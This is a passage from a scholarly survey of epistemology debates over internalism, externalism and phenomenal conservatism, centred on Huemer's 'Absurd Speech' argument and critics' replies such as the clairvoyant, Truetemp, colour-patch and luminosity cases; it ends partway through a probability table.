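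Bergmann also argues that Huemer's own view of memory leads to an Absurd Speech. In a 1999 paper, Huemer compares two beliefs that come with equally strong memory appearances and no defeaters. In one case, the person formed the belief through wishful thinking and has kept it ever since. In the other, a deceiving demon has just produced the appearance. Huemer concludes that only the second belief is justified. But one person could have both appearances and report that they seem equally good and that she accepts only one, for no apparent reason. More recently, in *Evidence Is Seemings*, Huemer has said that a person needs evidence to acquire a belief but not to keep it. Keeping it requires only the absence of defeaters and "the normal working of memory". That doesn't clearly remove the problem, because whether someone's memory is working normally need not affect how anything seems to her.

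### Norman the clairvoyant

BonJour used clairvoyance against externalism long before Huemer, in a case with only one belief. Norman's clairvoyance is completely reliable about certain subjects under conditions that usually obtain, but he has no evidence for or against the existence of clairvoyance or his having it. One day he comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City. A no-defeater condition easily handles BonJour's earlier cases in the same 1980 paper, in which clairvoyants ignore strong evidence against their beliefs or their powers, but Norman ignores no such evidence. BonJour objects that, from Norman's own perspective, it is an accident that his belief is true.

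Norman's case has a different target from Susan's. As Rockwood (2023) observes in *Internalism and Externalism in Early Modern Epistemology*, it is meant to show that evidence is *necessary* for justification. Someone can accept this and also hold that reliability is necessary, a mixed view that Rockwood attributes to Descartes, Locke and Hume. On that view, Norman's belief is unjustified because he lacks evidence, which is the verdict BonJour wanted. But if Susan's appearances count as evidence, the view still implies that she is justified in believing in the unicorn but not in the dog, so it still has to face the Absurd Speech.

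Externalists who think reliability is enough may reply that Norman *is* justified. In *The Problem with Trusting Unfamiliar Faculties*, Egeland (2020) discusses Sven Bernecker's suspicion that readers judge Norman harshly because they don't believe in clairvoyance. Wallis has a similar suspicion and suggests replacing clairvoyance with an unnamed, perfectly reliable process P. He thinks it is then far from obvious that a believer who uses P lacks knowledge. Egeland replies that Bernecker gives no principled reason to distrust our reactions to this case while trusting our reactions to other imaginary cases, such as brains in vats.

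Amia Srinivasan offers a case that makes the externalist verdict more attractive. Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, has dinner with a friend's family. The friend's father is polite and generous, but Nour leaves convinced that he is racist, though she can't point to anything he did to support this. He is racist, and she has unconsciously picked up on subtle cues. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Srinivasan thinks that Nour knows he is racist and that her belief is justified.

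Nour's case is a problem for anyone who requires believers to be able to give their reasons. It is less of a problem for Huemer, who can say that it strongly seems to her that her host is racist. To test his argument, we need a second case, in which Nour leaves another dinner equally convinced that a different host is racist, but only because she is tired and nervous. A reliabilist may say that only the first conviction is justified. But if Nour told a friend that both men struck her the same way and that, for no apparent reason, she believed only one of them was racist, the friend would be puzzled.

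Other externalists agree with BonJour that Norman's belief is unjustified and explain this in their own terms. In *How to Use Cognitive Faculties You Never Knew You Had*, Moon argues that a no-defeater requirement can explain it but a requirement of higher-level evidence (evidence about the standing of one's belief) cannot. In *System Reliabilism and basic beliefs*, Palermos (2021) objects that existing defeater-based accounts don't handle Norman or explain why a person's most basic beliefs aren't arbitrary from her own point of view. Proper functionalists such as Bergmann say that Norman's belief doesn't come from a properly functioning faculty. Daniel Breyer and John Greco say that his clairvoyance isn't properly integrated with the rest of his mind.

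Ghijsen (2016), in *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically*, rejects several of these answers and proposes another. People have largely unconscious mechanisms that check where information comes from and whether it fits with other information. Ghijsen treats these mechanisms as a system for preventing false beliefs, and holds that a belief is unjustified if the system would have blocked it when working properly. Norman's system should have blocked his belief, because his other senses don't support it and he doesn't recognise its source as trustworthy.

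Egeland tests Ghijsen's condition with a case set centuries later, when most people have become clairvoyant and their checking mechanisms have evolved to let clairvoyant beliefs through. Norbert Jr., a young man who has never been told about any of this, suddenly comes to believe that the President is in New York City. His mechanisms are working properly, so Ghijsen's condition doesn't rule out his belief, yet Egeland thinks he is no better off than Norman. Egeland stipulates that Norbert Jr.'s belief comes without any mental image. He has mixed feelings about Ghijsen's original version, in which a brief picture of the President in New York accompanies the belief, because the picture might justify the belief much as seeing does. A phenomenal conservative would expect those mixed feelings, because the picture may make it seem to the person that the President is there.

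Internalists who condemn Norman's belief but trust untested perception still face the reversed Absurd Speech, in which Susan believes only in the dog. Huemer compares this point with Ernest Sosa's 2000 reply to BonJour. BonJour's 1985 theory avoids the inconsistency by counting any belief as justified only if the believer justifiably believes that it has some feature and that beliefs with that feature are very likely to be true. As Egeland points out, such requirements threaten a regress of further justified beliefs and seem to leave small children and animals with no justified beliefs.

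### Truetemp

Keith Lehrer's Truetemp has a more ordinary ability than Norman. A surgeon has implanted a device in his head that accurately measures the temperature and produces thoughts about it. He accepts these thoughts without reflection and has no idea where they come from. He correctly thinks that it is 104 degrees. Lehrer denies that Truetemp knows this, since he doesn't know why the thought occurred to him or that such thoughts are almost always correct. Beebe, in *Reliabilism, truetemp and new perceptual faculties*, replies that Lehrer leaves so much out of the story that readers make mistaken assumptions about Truetemp's situation.

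The conditions that externalists use to explain Norman can also explain Truetemp. A proper functionalist may say that an implant has no proper function in a human mind. But this brings back Huemer's problem, because a person may be unable to detect whether a faculty has a proper function. Suppose that Truetemp's sense of the temperature comes from his skin on Monday and from the implant on Tuesday, and that it feels the same to him on both days. A theory on which only Monday's belief is justified implies that he may trust this sense on Monday but not on Tuesday. He could then say that the two beliefs seemed equally good to him and that he accepted only Monday's, for no apparent reason. Explaining why Norman or Truetemp is unjustified therefore does not answer the argument from indiscernible beliefs, because any explanation that appeals to something hidden from the believer supplies another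 external factor for Huemer's recipe.

Egeland judges from the literature that most philosophers share BonJour's and Lehrer's reactions to these cases. Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich (2001) surveyed students instead. In their version, a falling rock has rewired Charles's brain so that his estimates of the temperature are always right, though he doesn't realise it. He correctly comes to believe that it is 71 degrees in his room. The students were asked whether he really knows this or only believes it. Of 189 Western students, 61 (32%) answered that he knows, compared with 3 of 25 students of East Asian background (12%). Most students in both groups therefore sided with Lehrer. The East Asian group was small, and Hamid Seyedsayamdost (2015) found no significant ethnic differences when he repeated surveys from this study.

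Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Weinberg (2008) gave the case to roughly 200 students and varied what they read first. Students were more willing to say that Charles knows if they had just read about someone who clearly lacked knowledge, and less willing if they had just read about someone who clearly had it. Jennifer Wright (2010) also found an order effect. But in 2023 Adrian Ziółkowski and colleagues reported three larger replications in which the order made no difference.

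All these surveys asked about knowledge. A student who denies that Charles knows the temperature may think that his belief is unjustified, or that it is justified and something else is missing. The surveys also asked about one belief at a time, whereas Huemer's argument depends on how we react to someone who has two beliefs that seem equally good and keeps only one.

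## Which kind of internalism does the argument support?

Huemer's argument also threatens some theories that many philosophers would count as internalist. Susan's two sources differ in reliability, a fact outside her mind, but the argument works for any difference that need not affect how things seem to her. People can be mistaken about their own pains and emotions, so a theory that bases justification on a person's actual mental states can also lead to an Absurd Speech.

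### Two pairs of pains

In *Phenomenal Conservatism and the Internalist Intuition*, Huemer's first target is the acquaintance theory. *Acquaintance* is direct awareness of a fact, usually a fact about one's own mind. Huemer begins with a simple version of the theory, on which a person has non-inferential justification for a belief (justification that doesn't rest on other beliefs) if and only if she is acquainted with the fact that makes the belief true. Nobody can be acquainted with a fact that doesn't exist, so this kind of justification guarantees that the belief is true.

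Suppose a man has a toothache and a sore knee that seem to him equally intense, though the toothache is in fact slightly milder. The next day he has two pains that seem equally intense and really are, and he is acquainted with that fact. He has no reason to doubt himself on either day, and no other grounds for comparing the pains. The simple theory implies that he should suspend judgement about the first pair and believe that the second pair were equal. If he did, he could say that both pairs seemed equally intense and that he had no reason to trust himself more on the second day, yet he believed only of the second pair that they were equal.

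Some readers will doubt that one pain can be milder than another without seeming so. Huemer replies that another example would do. He needs only one possible case in which someone seems to be acquainted with a fact about his own mind, has no grounds for doubting this, and is mistaken.

### Indignation and resentment

The simple theory implies that no one can be justified in a mistaken belief about their own mind, but most philosophers want to allow that someone can be. Huemer therefore considers an amendment that he derives from Richard Fumerton, the leading acquaintance theorist. On this version, a person has non-inferential justification for believing something if and only if she is acquainted with a fact *sufficiently similar* to the one that would make it true. This works for the pains, because on the first day the man was acquainted with the fact that his pains were almost equal, which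 is very similar to their being equal. He was therefore justified on both days.

To challenge the amended theory, Huemer needs two different states that seem alike. He supposes that people sometimes confuse resentment with indignation, although the two emotions evolved separately, serve different functions, have different causes, involve different brain states and lead to different behaviour. On Monday Sam feels resentment, but it seems to him to be indignation. On Tuesday he feels indignation, which seems to him just like Monday's emotion. The similarity theory implies that his belief that he feels indignation is justified on Tuesday but not on Monday, so he can give the Absurd Speech about his own feelings.

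The theory could appeal to *apparent* similarity instead. Sam would then be justified on both days, because Monday's resentment seemed to him to be like indignation. But this is too generous. If Sam's emotion seems to him to be resentment, and resentment also seems to him rather like indignation, he would be irrational to conclude that he feels indignation. The theories give the following verdicts on whether each belief has some justification:

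| | The unequal pains are equal | "I feel indignation", when resentment seems to be indignation | "I feel indignation", when resentment seems only similar to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acquaintance | No | No | No |
| Similarity | Yes | No | No |
| Apparent similarity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Phenomenal conservatism | Yes | Yes | No |

Huemer thinks the last row is right, but an acquaintance theorist could contest the second column. Nearly all the differences Huemer lists between the two emotions are ones a scientist would discover, whereas Sam is acquainted with how his emotion feels. Two emotions that are very hard to tell apart from the inside may well feel very similar, and that may be the only similarity that counts. To answer this, Huemer would need an example of a person who mistakes one feeling for another that feels quite different.

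Tucker, in *Acquaintance and Fallible Non-Inferential Justification*, raises a different problem for Fumerton. Suppose a woman mistakes an itch that is almost a pain for a pain. If she is acquainted with the fact that it is a painless itch, that fact can hardly support her belief, since it guarantees that the belief is false. If she is acquainted only with features that the itch shares with pains, she needs a reason to think that sensations with those features are usually pains, because things of different kinds can share many features, as Tucker's minivan and his friend's do, though one is a Toyota and the other a Honda. She could learn this only from experience, and then her justification would rest partly on other beliefs.

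### Why mental states and awareness are not enough

Huemer uses Sam to choose between his five versions of internalism. Sam's mental state changes from resentment to indignation, so a view on which justification depends only on mental states allows his justification to change too. The versions that appeal to awareness also allow this, because a person can be aware only of what is really there. On Monday, Sam feels no indignation, so he is not aware of it and could not become aware of it, through introspection or otherwise. On Tuesday he is aware of it. But how things seem to him stays the same, so only Appearance Internalism implies that his justification does too.

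This doesn't show that the other versions are false. Huemer thinks that all of them except the one requiring actual awareness are plausibly true. Appearances are mental states, so Appearance Internalism implies that justification supervenes on mental states. He objects that the other versions don't explain why the Absurd Speech is absurd, because they allow differences in justification that the person has no way to notice. Feldman and Conee's mentalism passes his test only if mental differences never affect justification except through how things seem.

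### Does phenomenal conservatism follow?

Appearance Internalism leaves open which beliefs a person's appearances support. It is consistent even with a perverse theory on which people are justified in believing whatever seems *false* to them. Phenomenal conservatism adds that an appearance supports its own content.

Huemer argues that phenomenal conservatism is the natural way to fill the gap. If appearances determine what Susan may believe about the dog, then surely the most relevant one is the appearance that there is a dog, and it counts in favour of the belief. He also thinks that other plausible principles depend on phenomenal conservatism. For example, a belief may lose its justification if it seems to come from an unreliable source. He thinks this could happen only if the appearance of unreliability gave the person some justification for thinking that the source was unreliable, as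 phenomenal conservatism implies.

This argument depends on there being no good alternative, and critics have proposed several.

### Hasan's defence of classical foundationalism

*Classical foundationalists* hold that a person's most basic beliefs about particular facts concern her own mind, and that beliefs about the outside world need support from these. In *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism*, Huemer (2007) argues that this view cannot explain how a mistaken belief about one's own mind can be justified. His example is a common account of how philosophers came to think that water might not have been H2O. They had the intuition that something with the surface properties of water might not have been H2O, and mistook it for an intuition about water itself. Their awareness of the first intuition can't make it probable that they had the second, since the two have different contents. Huemer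 concludes that their belief that they had the second intuition was justified simply because they seemed to have it. If seeming is enough here, he sees no reason why it shouldn't also be enough in perception.

Ali Hasan replied in 2013 with a principle that Tucker quotes. If a person is directly aware that some feature of her experience seems to be, say, pink, and this makes it probable for her that the feature is pink, then she has some justification for believing that it is. Hasan thinks that this awareness usually does make it probable, because the best explanation available to her is that the feature is pink. Sam is directly aware on both days of seeming to feel indignation, and on both days the best explanation available to him is that he does feel it. On Hasan's view, then, Sam is justified both times and has no Absurd Speech to give.

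A difference of degree may remain. On Tuesday Sam is acquainted with his indignation itself, which on Fumerton's theory can give him infallible justification. If this is stronger than the justification he had on Monday, he may be entitled to more confidence on Tuesday, though he notices no difference. Hasan (2013), in *Internalist Foundationalism and the Sellarsian Dilemma*, suggests how this could be so. He holds that acquaintance can improve a person's perspective on the truth even if she doesn't recognise it as acquaintance. But Huemer's argument is meant to rule out this kind of unnoticed advantage.

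In the same paper, Hasan asks why an appearance should justify anything by itself. A table's seeming red may incline someone to believe that it is red, but this is a psychological fact about her. If she treats the appearance as evidence, it "cuts both ways", since a white table under red lights would look the same. Hasan thinks she needs some reason to prefer the explanation that the table is red.

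Tucker thinks that Hasan's principle fails whichever way we understand "makes it probable". If a seeming makes its content probable only given what the person has learned about the world, then her justification is partly inferential. If a seeming necessarily makes its content probable, then it is hard to see why the principle should apply only to introspection, since someone can be just as directly aware of its seeming that there is a tiger nearby as of its seeming that she is in pain. Hasan would then be close to phenomenal conservatism, which he wanted to avoid.

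### Phenomenal explanationism

Kevin McCain and Luca Moretti accept that appearances justify beliefs about the outside world, but deny that appearances do this by themselves. On their theory, *phenomenal explanationism*, an appearance gives a person some justification for believing a proposition only if that proposition's truth is an indispensable part of the best available explanation of the appearance, given all her evidence. She need not know that this condition is met.

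In *Reflective awareness, phenomenal conservatism, and phenomenal explanationism*, McCain and Moretti argue for this by considering what happens when people reflect on their experiences. Suppose a person seems to see a dog on the trail ahead. Normally she doesn't think about her experience, and the dog simply seems to be there. Now suppose she notices that she is having a visual experience, which might be misleading. McCain and Moretti think that the visual image remains, but that she no longer experiences the dog as present. The appearance loses its *forcefulness*, the "feel of truth" that phenomenal conservatives think makes it a source of justification. So according to phenomenal conservatism, she now needs some further reason to trust it. According to phenomenal explanationism, nothing important has changed, because the dog's being there is still part of the best explanation of what she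 sees.

Reflection probably does not have this effect. A stick in water still looks bent to someone who is sure it is straight, so it is hard to see why the dog would stop seeming present to someone who merely notices that she is seeing it.

McAllister (2024), in *Seeming and reflective awareness*, denies that phenomenal explanationism has any advantage in answering the sceptic. According to McCain and Moretti, in *Defending Phenomenal Explanationism*, he thinks their objection assumes that becoming aware of any possibility of error removes the justification an appearance gives a person. McAllister replies that only serious possibilities do this. If she got a poor look at the animal and knows there are coyotes around, she should hesitate, but the mere possibility that she is living in a computer simulation shouldn't worry her. McCain and Moretti agree that the distinction matters, but they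 say her background evidence determines which possibilities are serious by affecting what best explains the appearance. They conclude that McAllister has adopted their theory. A phenomenal conservative could reply that background evidence has always mattered on her view, because it can supply defeaters.

McAllister also objects that people don't usually believe that there is a dog *because* its presence would best explain their experience. If appearances justify beliefs through such explanations, most ordinary beliefs are not properly based on what justifies them. He returned to this point in 2026, in *Phenomenal Explanationism and Doxastic Justification*. McCain and Moretti answer that a reflective person's belief is properly based if it comes from an undefeated appearance that her total evidence supports it, and that for unreflective people a disposition to have such appearances is enough.

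Susan is reflecting when she gives the Absurd Speech, so if McCain and Moretti are right, both her experiences have by then lost any power to justify beliefs on their own. This doesn't make the speech any more sensible, since both experiences have lost that power equally. A person can therefore accept Huemer's conclusion about Susan, and perhaps Appearance Internalism too, without accepting his explanation of how appearances justify beliefs.

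The case of Susan leaves open whether appearances justify beliefs. Huemer's *self-defeat argument* is a separate attempt to show that they do. He observes that people base their beliefs on how things seem to them, with a few exceptions such as self-deception. Philosophers who reject phenomenal conservatism, for instance, do so because it seems false to them. If appearances don't justify beliefs, their rejection of it is unjustified, along with nearly everything else they believe. McCain and Moretti reply that phenomenal conservatism could be false even if appearances do justify beliefs. For example, an appearance might justify a belief because the belief's truth best explains the appearance. A philosopher who rejects phenomenal conservatism because it seems false could then be justified.

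### Bergmann's dilemma

Michael Bergmann, the proper functionalist who replied to Huemer in 2013, has a more general objection to internalism. He thinks internalists want a justified belief to be more than a "stray hunch" from the believer's point of view. They therefore require her to be aware of something that contributes to the belief's justification, such as her evidence. Bergmann asks what this awareness involves.

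The required awareness might be *strong*, meaning that the believer conceives of her evidence as relevant to the belief's truth or justification. But that conception would then contribute to the belief's justification too, so she would have to conceive of it as relevant as well. Each step requires a more complicated thought than the last, and no human could complete the series. Or the awareness might be *weak*, meaning that she is aware of the evidence without conceiving of it as relevant. Then, Bergmann argues, it could still be an accident from her point of view that her belief is true. Internalists raised this same objection to externalism in the case of Norman the clairvoyant, so weak awareness would give them no advantage over externalists.

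Huemer could decline to choose, because Appearance Internalism doesn't mention awareness. But he motivates it by saying that a rational person should be able to approve of her beliefs on reflection, so Bergmann's question is hard to avoid. Moretti and Piazza, in *Phenomenal Conservatism and Bergmann's Dilemma*, grant that internalists need an awareness requirement, and argue that weak awareness is enough for phenomenal conservatism.

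In Bergmann's example, something seems true to a person, but a mental malfunction prevents her from taking this as a reason to believe it. She believes it anyway, for a silly reason or for none, and happens to be right. Moretti and Piazza agree that her success is an accident from her point of view. But she doesn't base her belief on its seeming true, so the example shows nothing about people who do.

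They then distinguish two ways in which a mental state can support a belief. A pain in a woman's leg directly supports her belief that her leg hurts. It also supports her belief that the anaesthetic has worn off, but only indirectly, because she infers this from the fact that her leg hurts. For the inference to be good, she has to see the connection. Someone who notices white spots in a friend's mouth and concludes that the friend has measles is right only by luck if he has no idea that such spots are a sign of the disease. Moretti and Piazza think that Bergmann's demand for strong awareness is reasonable for indirect support but not for direct support. When something seems true to a person and she believes it on that basis, she doesn't use the appearance as a premise. The appearance already presents the thing as true, so from her point of view it isn't an accident that her belief is true.

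This reply depends on Hasan's question of whether something's striking a person as true improves her position or only moves her to believe it. Hasan himself thinks that internalists can accept weak awareness, and in *Classical Foundationalism and Bergmann's Dilemma for Internalism* (2011) he argues that classical foundationalists can do so without giving up their main motivation. On Fumerton's theory, a person can be acquainted with a fact, with her thought about it, and with the correspondence between them. When she is, everything that makes her thought true is present to her, whether or not she forms any further judgement about it.

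### One model for all justification?

Declan Smithies grants that every appearance gives some justification. But in *On the Global Ambitions of Phenomenal Conservatism*, he argues that Huemer mistakenly takes a model that suits only perception and extends it to all justification. When someone sees a cat, an experience stands between the cat and her belief, and it may mislead her. For introspection, Huemer needs an appearance that likewise stands between her experience and her belief about that experience.

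Smithies doubts that such appearances exist, and borrows an experiment from Sydney Shoemaker. In the experiment, you hold up both hands and shift your attention from one to the other, then try to shift it from your visual *experience* of one hand to your visual experience of the other. According to Shoemaker, the only difference the second time is that you are thinking about your experiences.

If introspective appearances do exist, Smithies thinks, phenomenal conservatism puts no limit on how wrong a rational person can be about her own mind. He imagines a philosopher who is sitting in his office and having the usual experiences of doing so, but to whom it introspectively seems that he is having the experiences of playing basketball for the Lakers. If he has no defeaters, phenomenal conservatism implies that he is justified in believing that this is what his experiences are like. A belief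 that he is in his office would then conflict with what he takes his experience to be, and a belief that he is on a basketball court would conflict with what he sees. Perhaps no human mind could go so wrong, though people with Anton's syndrome are blind and believe that they can see. Smithies argues that an unusual psychology is not irrational in itself, so phenomenal conservatism can't explain what is wrong with the philosopher.

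Logic raises the same difficulty. Suppose the following argument seems valid to someone: if it rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it rained. Huemer can say she is justified in accepting it, as he says of a skilled mathematician who makes a subtle mistake in a proof. But he would have to say the same of someone to whom *every* fallacy seems valid and every valid argument seems invalid. Smithies thinks such a person is plainly irrational, however things seem to her.

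On Smithies's preferred view, a person's evidence includes all her experiences, as well as her beliefs and desires, and an experience is conclusive evidence of its own existence. The philosopher in his office is therefore irrational, because he overlooks conclusive evidence about his own experience. But if resentment and indignation feel even slightly different, Sam was irrational on Monday for the same reason. In that case, his belief that he felt indignation was unjustified on Monday and justified on Tuesday, even though he can still say that the two days seemed exactly alike. Smithies can answer that a fully rational person would have told the two feelings apart. That seems a fair criticism of the philosopher but a harsh one of Sam, since most people could make his mistake.

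## What is it for two beliefs to appear alike, and can the believer tell?

Sam mistook resentment for indignation, and Huemer's remedy was to make justification depend on how things seem to Sam rather than on what he feels. This works only if the same problem doesn't arise for appearances. But appearances are mental states too, and a person might take two of them to be alike when they differ slightly. So "these two beliefs appear alike" can mean either that the appearances are alike or that the believer takes them to be alike, and the argument from indiscernible beliefs relies on both meanings.

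### Matching and seeming to match

Two beliefs *match* if the appearances that bear on them are the same in every epistemically relevant respect, that is, if they are equally clear, firm, and coherent with whatever else seems true to the person. Two beliefs *seem to match* if it seems to the person that they match. The difference is like that between two coins weighing the same and feeling equally heavy in the hand.

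Condition (iv) in Huemer's recipe is that it seems to Susan that she is in the same epistemic position towards the dog and the unicorn. This requires her two beliefs to seem to her to match. Appearance Internalism holds that justification supervenes on how things seem, so it guarantees equal justification only for beliefs that do match. In *Phenomenal Conservatism and the Internalist Intuition*, Huemer moves from seeming to match to matching without noting the difference. He states the central intuition of internalism in terms of cases where "everything seems to a subject to be the same", but explains the phrase mostly by the clarity, firmness and coherence of Susan's two appearances, which bear on whether they match.

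The difference between the two kinds of likeness doesn't affect Susan's own case, because Huemer stipulates both, and reliabilism still implies that her two beliefs differ in justification. But it matters when we ask which general principle the Absurd Speech supports. A speaker can report only what she can tell, and her speech would sound just as absurd if the two appearances differed slightly in a way she couldn't detect. So the absurdity seems to support what we can call the *parity principle*: if two beliefs seem to a person to match, and she has no reason to suspect otherwise, then they are equally justified for her.

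### A hundred patches

The parity principle is false. Suppose Vera, who has good eyesight, looks at a hundred colour patches in a row. Each is so close in shade to the next that she can't tell neighbours apart, but patch 1 is plainly red and patch 100 is plainly orange. For each patch, Vera considers whether it is red.

Patches 1 and 2 look the same to Vera, so the belief that patch 1 is red and the belief that patch 2 is red seem to match. According to the parity principle, they are equally justified. The same goes for every other pair of neighbouring patches. Equal justification is transitive, so after 99 steps the principle implies that the belief that patch 100 is red is as well justified as the belief that patch 1 is red. Yet patch 100 looks orange to Vera, and she has no justification for thinking it red. Seeming to match is not transitive, because patches 1 and 100 obviously look different.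 It therefore cannot guarantee equal justification, which is transitive.

Huemer might object that Vera can see the whole row and knows that it runs from red to orange. This gives her some reason to suspect that each patch is slightly less red than the one before, and the parity principle applies only when she has no such reason. We can remove that reason by changing the story so that Vera sees one patch a day for a hundred days and can remember only the previous day's colour. Each day the patch seems to her just like yesterday's, and she has no inkling that anything is changing. The parity principle again implies that she is as justified in calling the last patch red as she was in calling the first one red.

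The paradox of the heap may look similar, since removing a single grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but it depends on a vague word. The parity principle isn't vague, because it requires *exactly* equal justification, and we can reject it.

The row also shows that appearances can differ without the person noticing. If each patch looked exactly the same to Vera as its neighbour, the first and last would look exactly the same to her. They don't, so at least one pair of neighbours differ in how they look to her, although she can't detect the difference.

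### Can an internalist be forced into the Absurd Speech?

The series of patches doesn't refute Appearance Internalism, because the view requires equal justification only for beliefs that match in appearance, and some beliefs on neighbouring days don't match. But the view then allows the kind of speech that Huemer used as an objection to rival views. Vera is justified on day 1 in believing that the patch is red, but not on day 100. If there is a last day on which she is justified, say day 57, then she loses her justification on day 58 because of a change in appearance that she can't notice. She could say that today's patch seems exactly like yesterday's, that she has no reason to trust her eyes more on one day than on the other, and that she believed yesterday's patch was red but doesn't believe today's is, for no apparent reason.

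An internalist can soften this by treating justification as a matter of degree. Suppose it drops by one point a day on a scale of a hundred. Vera would then say only that she is very slightly less confident today than yesterday, which is hardly objectionable. Still, she began by believing the patch was red and will end by denying it, so if belief requires a certain level of confidence, she must cross that level at some point.

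She cannot reasonably avoid such a change. It is rational for her to call the patch red on day 1 and orange on day 100, so on some day her attitude must differ from the day before, though the two patches seem alike to her. If she always treated two beliefs the same when they seemed to match, she would keep calling the patches red until she was saying it of one that looked orange. This counts against step 7 of the numbered argument, according to which the Absurd Speech could never truly report a rational state of mind.

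Susan, by contrast, can believe in both animals, or in neither, without difficulty elsewhere. An internalist can therefore restrict step 7 to the claim that it is irrational to treat seemingly matching beliefs differently *when nothing compels one to*. By that standard, Susan's speech is still irrational, and so would Clara's be if she trusted her eye and not her ear. An externalist will reply that Huemer has now let one kind of hidden difference affect justification, and must explain why the others don't.

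### Feeling cold at dawn

The patches show that a person can miss a difference between two appearances. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson argues for a broader limit on self-knowledge. He calls a condition *luminous* if, whenever it obtains, one is in a position to know that it does. He holds that even natural candidates, such as being in pain, feeling cold and having something appear to one to be so, are not luminous, and that only trivial conditions are, such as those that always obtain. In a note, Huemer cites Williamson's chapter on luminosity as a persuasive argument that people are fallible about all types of mental states.

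Srinivasan (2013) gives a compact version of the argument in *Are We Luminous?*. A woman wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon. All morning she concentrates on whether she feels cold, so if she is in a position to know that she does, she knows it. The morning can be divided into milliseconds, 21.6 million of them if dawn is at six.

1. Suppose that feeling cold is luminous. Then at every moment when she feels cold, she knows that she does.
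2. If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later.
3. She feels cold at dawn.
4. So she knows at dawn that she feels cold (by 1), and feels cold a millisecond later (by 2). She therefore knows it then too, and so on through the morning.
5. So she feels cold at noon.

But she feels hot at noon, so one of the assumptions is false. The third is stipulated in the story. Williamson keeps the second and rejects the first.

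His reason for the second is that knowledge has to be safe from error. In Srinivasan's example, you look out of a window and correctly believe that it is raining, but a prankster has put up a screen showing a film of rain. You don't know that it is raining, because you could easily have believed it just after the rain had stopped. Likewise, if the woman is about to stop feeling cold, she could easily have gone on believing she was cold just after the feeling had stopped, so her present belief is too close to error to be knowledge.

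In *Luminosity Regained*, Berker finds the safety requirement plausible but denies that it supports the second assumption. Safety rules out false *beliefs* in similar situations, but it allows situations in which the woman no longer feels cold and no longer believes that she does. To derive the second assumption from safety, Williamson would need some further principle, such as that whenever she believes at one millisecond that she feels cold, she believes it at the next. That principle does lead to a heap paradox, because it implies that she still believes at noon that she feels cold.

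Berker suggests that feeling cold and believing that one feels cold may be connected by their nature, so that someone who has done everything she can to decide whether she feels cold believes that she does only if it is true. In that case her belief never outlasts the feeling. Philosophers who think we have special access to our own minds typically think so because they accept such a connection, so Williamson can't just assume that there is none.

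Srinivasan answers that safety concerns what could easily have happened as well as what did. People have stable dispositions to believe things. Someone who sees a jar of 1,000 marbles and thinks it holds a lot is disposed to think the same of a jar of 999. Similarly, the woman is disposed to think that she feels cold in the first moment when she doesn't, and this disposition is enough to prevent her from knowing that she feels cold a moment earlier, whether or not she makes the mistake. Berker had considered a version of this proposal and objected that applying it repeatedly implies that a person could feel as if she were in the centre of the sun and believe that she felt cold. Srinivasan replies that each case in a series can be similar to the next without the last being similar to the first, and that Berker's case is very unlike the original one.

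Srinivasan also has an argument for readers who accept Berker's tie between feeling and belief. A millisecond after the woman stops feeling cold, and so stops believing that she does, she is still almost as confident as before that she feels cold. Srinivasan thinks that misplaced confidence in such a similar case also prevents knowledge. But Barz argues in *Luminosity Guaranteed* that, on a certain view of the concepts we use for our own experiences, feelings of this kind are luminous even if knowledge does require safety from misplaced confidence.

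This dispute affects what Vera can say in her own defence. Suppose that its seeming red to her and its *not* seeming red to her are both luminous. Then on day 58 she is in a position to know that it no longer seems red, and she can say that yesterday's patch seemed red and today's doesn't. That may be an odd remark from someone who sees no difference in shade, but it isn't the Absurd Speech. If Williamson is right, she may be unable to give this answer.

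Huemer has recently suggested something close to the tie that Berker describes. In *Evidence Is Seemings*, he says that conscious states may be identical with their own appearances, so that the appearance of being in pain just is the pain. But he can't rely on this much, because his objection to the simple acquaintance theory depends on a case in which two pains seem equally intense but are not.

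### Neighbouring shades and the speckled hen

Unnoticed differences also raise a problem for phenomenal conservatism. In *Not So Phenomenal!*, Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio examine a strong form of it, the claim that if it seems to someone that *p*, the seeming gives her enough justification to believe *p* unless something defeats that justification. In terms of probability, they take this to mean that when it seems to her that *p* and she has no other evidence, the probability of *p* should rise above one half.

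The simplest way to work this out is Bayesian. When she learns that it seems to her that *p*, the new probability of *p* is its earlier probability conditional on its seeming so to her. But this model makes her certain of how things seem to her. If two shades of red, Red27 and Red28, are close enough, she can't be certain which of them an object seems to have.

A more flexible model, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, lets an experience raise a probability without raising it to certainty. Suppose that an object may look to someone to have any of five neighbouring shades, or may give her no appearance at all, and that she begins by giving each of these six possibilities a probability of one sixth. The object looks Red3, but since she can't tell the shades apart perfectly, the probability that it looks Red3 rises only to one half. Suppose also that the probability that it is Red3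 is 0.8 if it looks Red3, and at most 0.2 on each of the other possibilities. Then the probability that it is Red3 is at most 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, or one half, so the object's looking Red3 hasn't made it more likely than not that it is Red3.

Gilbert Ryle raised this worry against A. J. Ayer's theory of perception, and Roderick Chisholm made it famous in 1942 as the problem of the speckled hen. Suppose someone glances at a hen with 48 speckles in view. The viewer's experience may present all 48, but she couldn't tell it from an experience of 47, and she doesn't seem justified in believing that there are exactly 48.

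In the talk *Not So Phenomenal!*, which has the same title as the joint paper, Lasonen-Aarnio (2017) draws a dilemma from such cases. If people can always tell their appearances apart, phenomenal conservatives have to explain what makes appearances so unlike other mental states. If they can't always do so, whether a belief is justified depends partly on the person's ability to tell her appearances apart. That ability needn't affect how anything seems to her, and externalists say that factors of this kind matter.

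### The dart in the middle of the board

Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio have a second objection, which holds even if people have perfect access to their appearances. A dart may look as if it has landed in the exact center of a dartboard, or two sticks may look exactly the same length. Pairs of sticks that nearly match are far more common than pairs that match exactly, and both would look equal to someone with ordinary eyesight. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio assign probabilities in the stick case, starting from even odds that one's eyesight is perfect.

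| How the sticks could come to seem exactly equal | Probability |
|---|---|
| Imperfect eyesight, sticks close but unequal | 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0005 |
| Imperfect eyesight, sticks exactly equal | 0.5 × 0.00001 × 0.9 = 0.0000045 |
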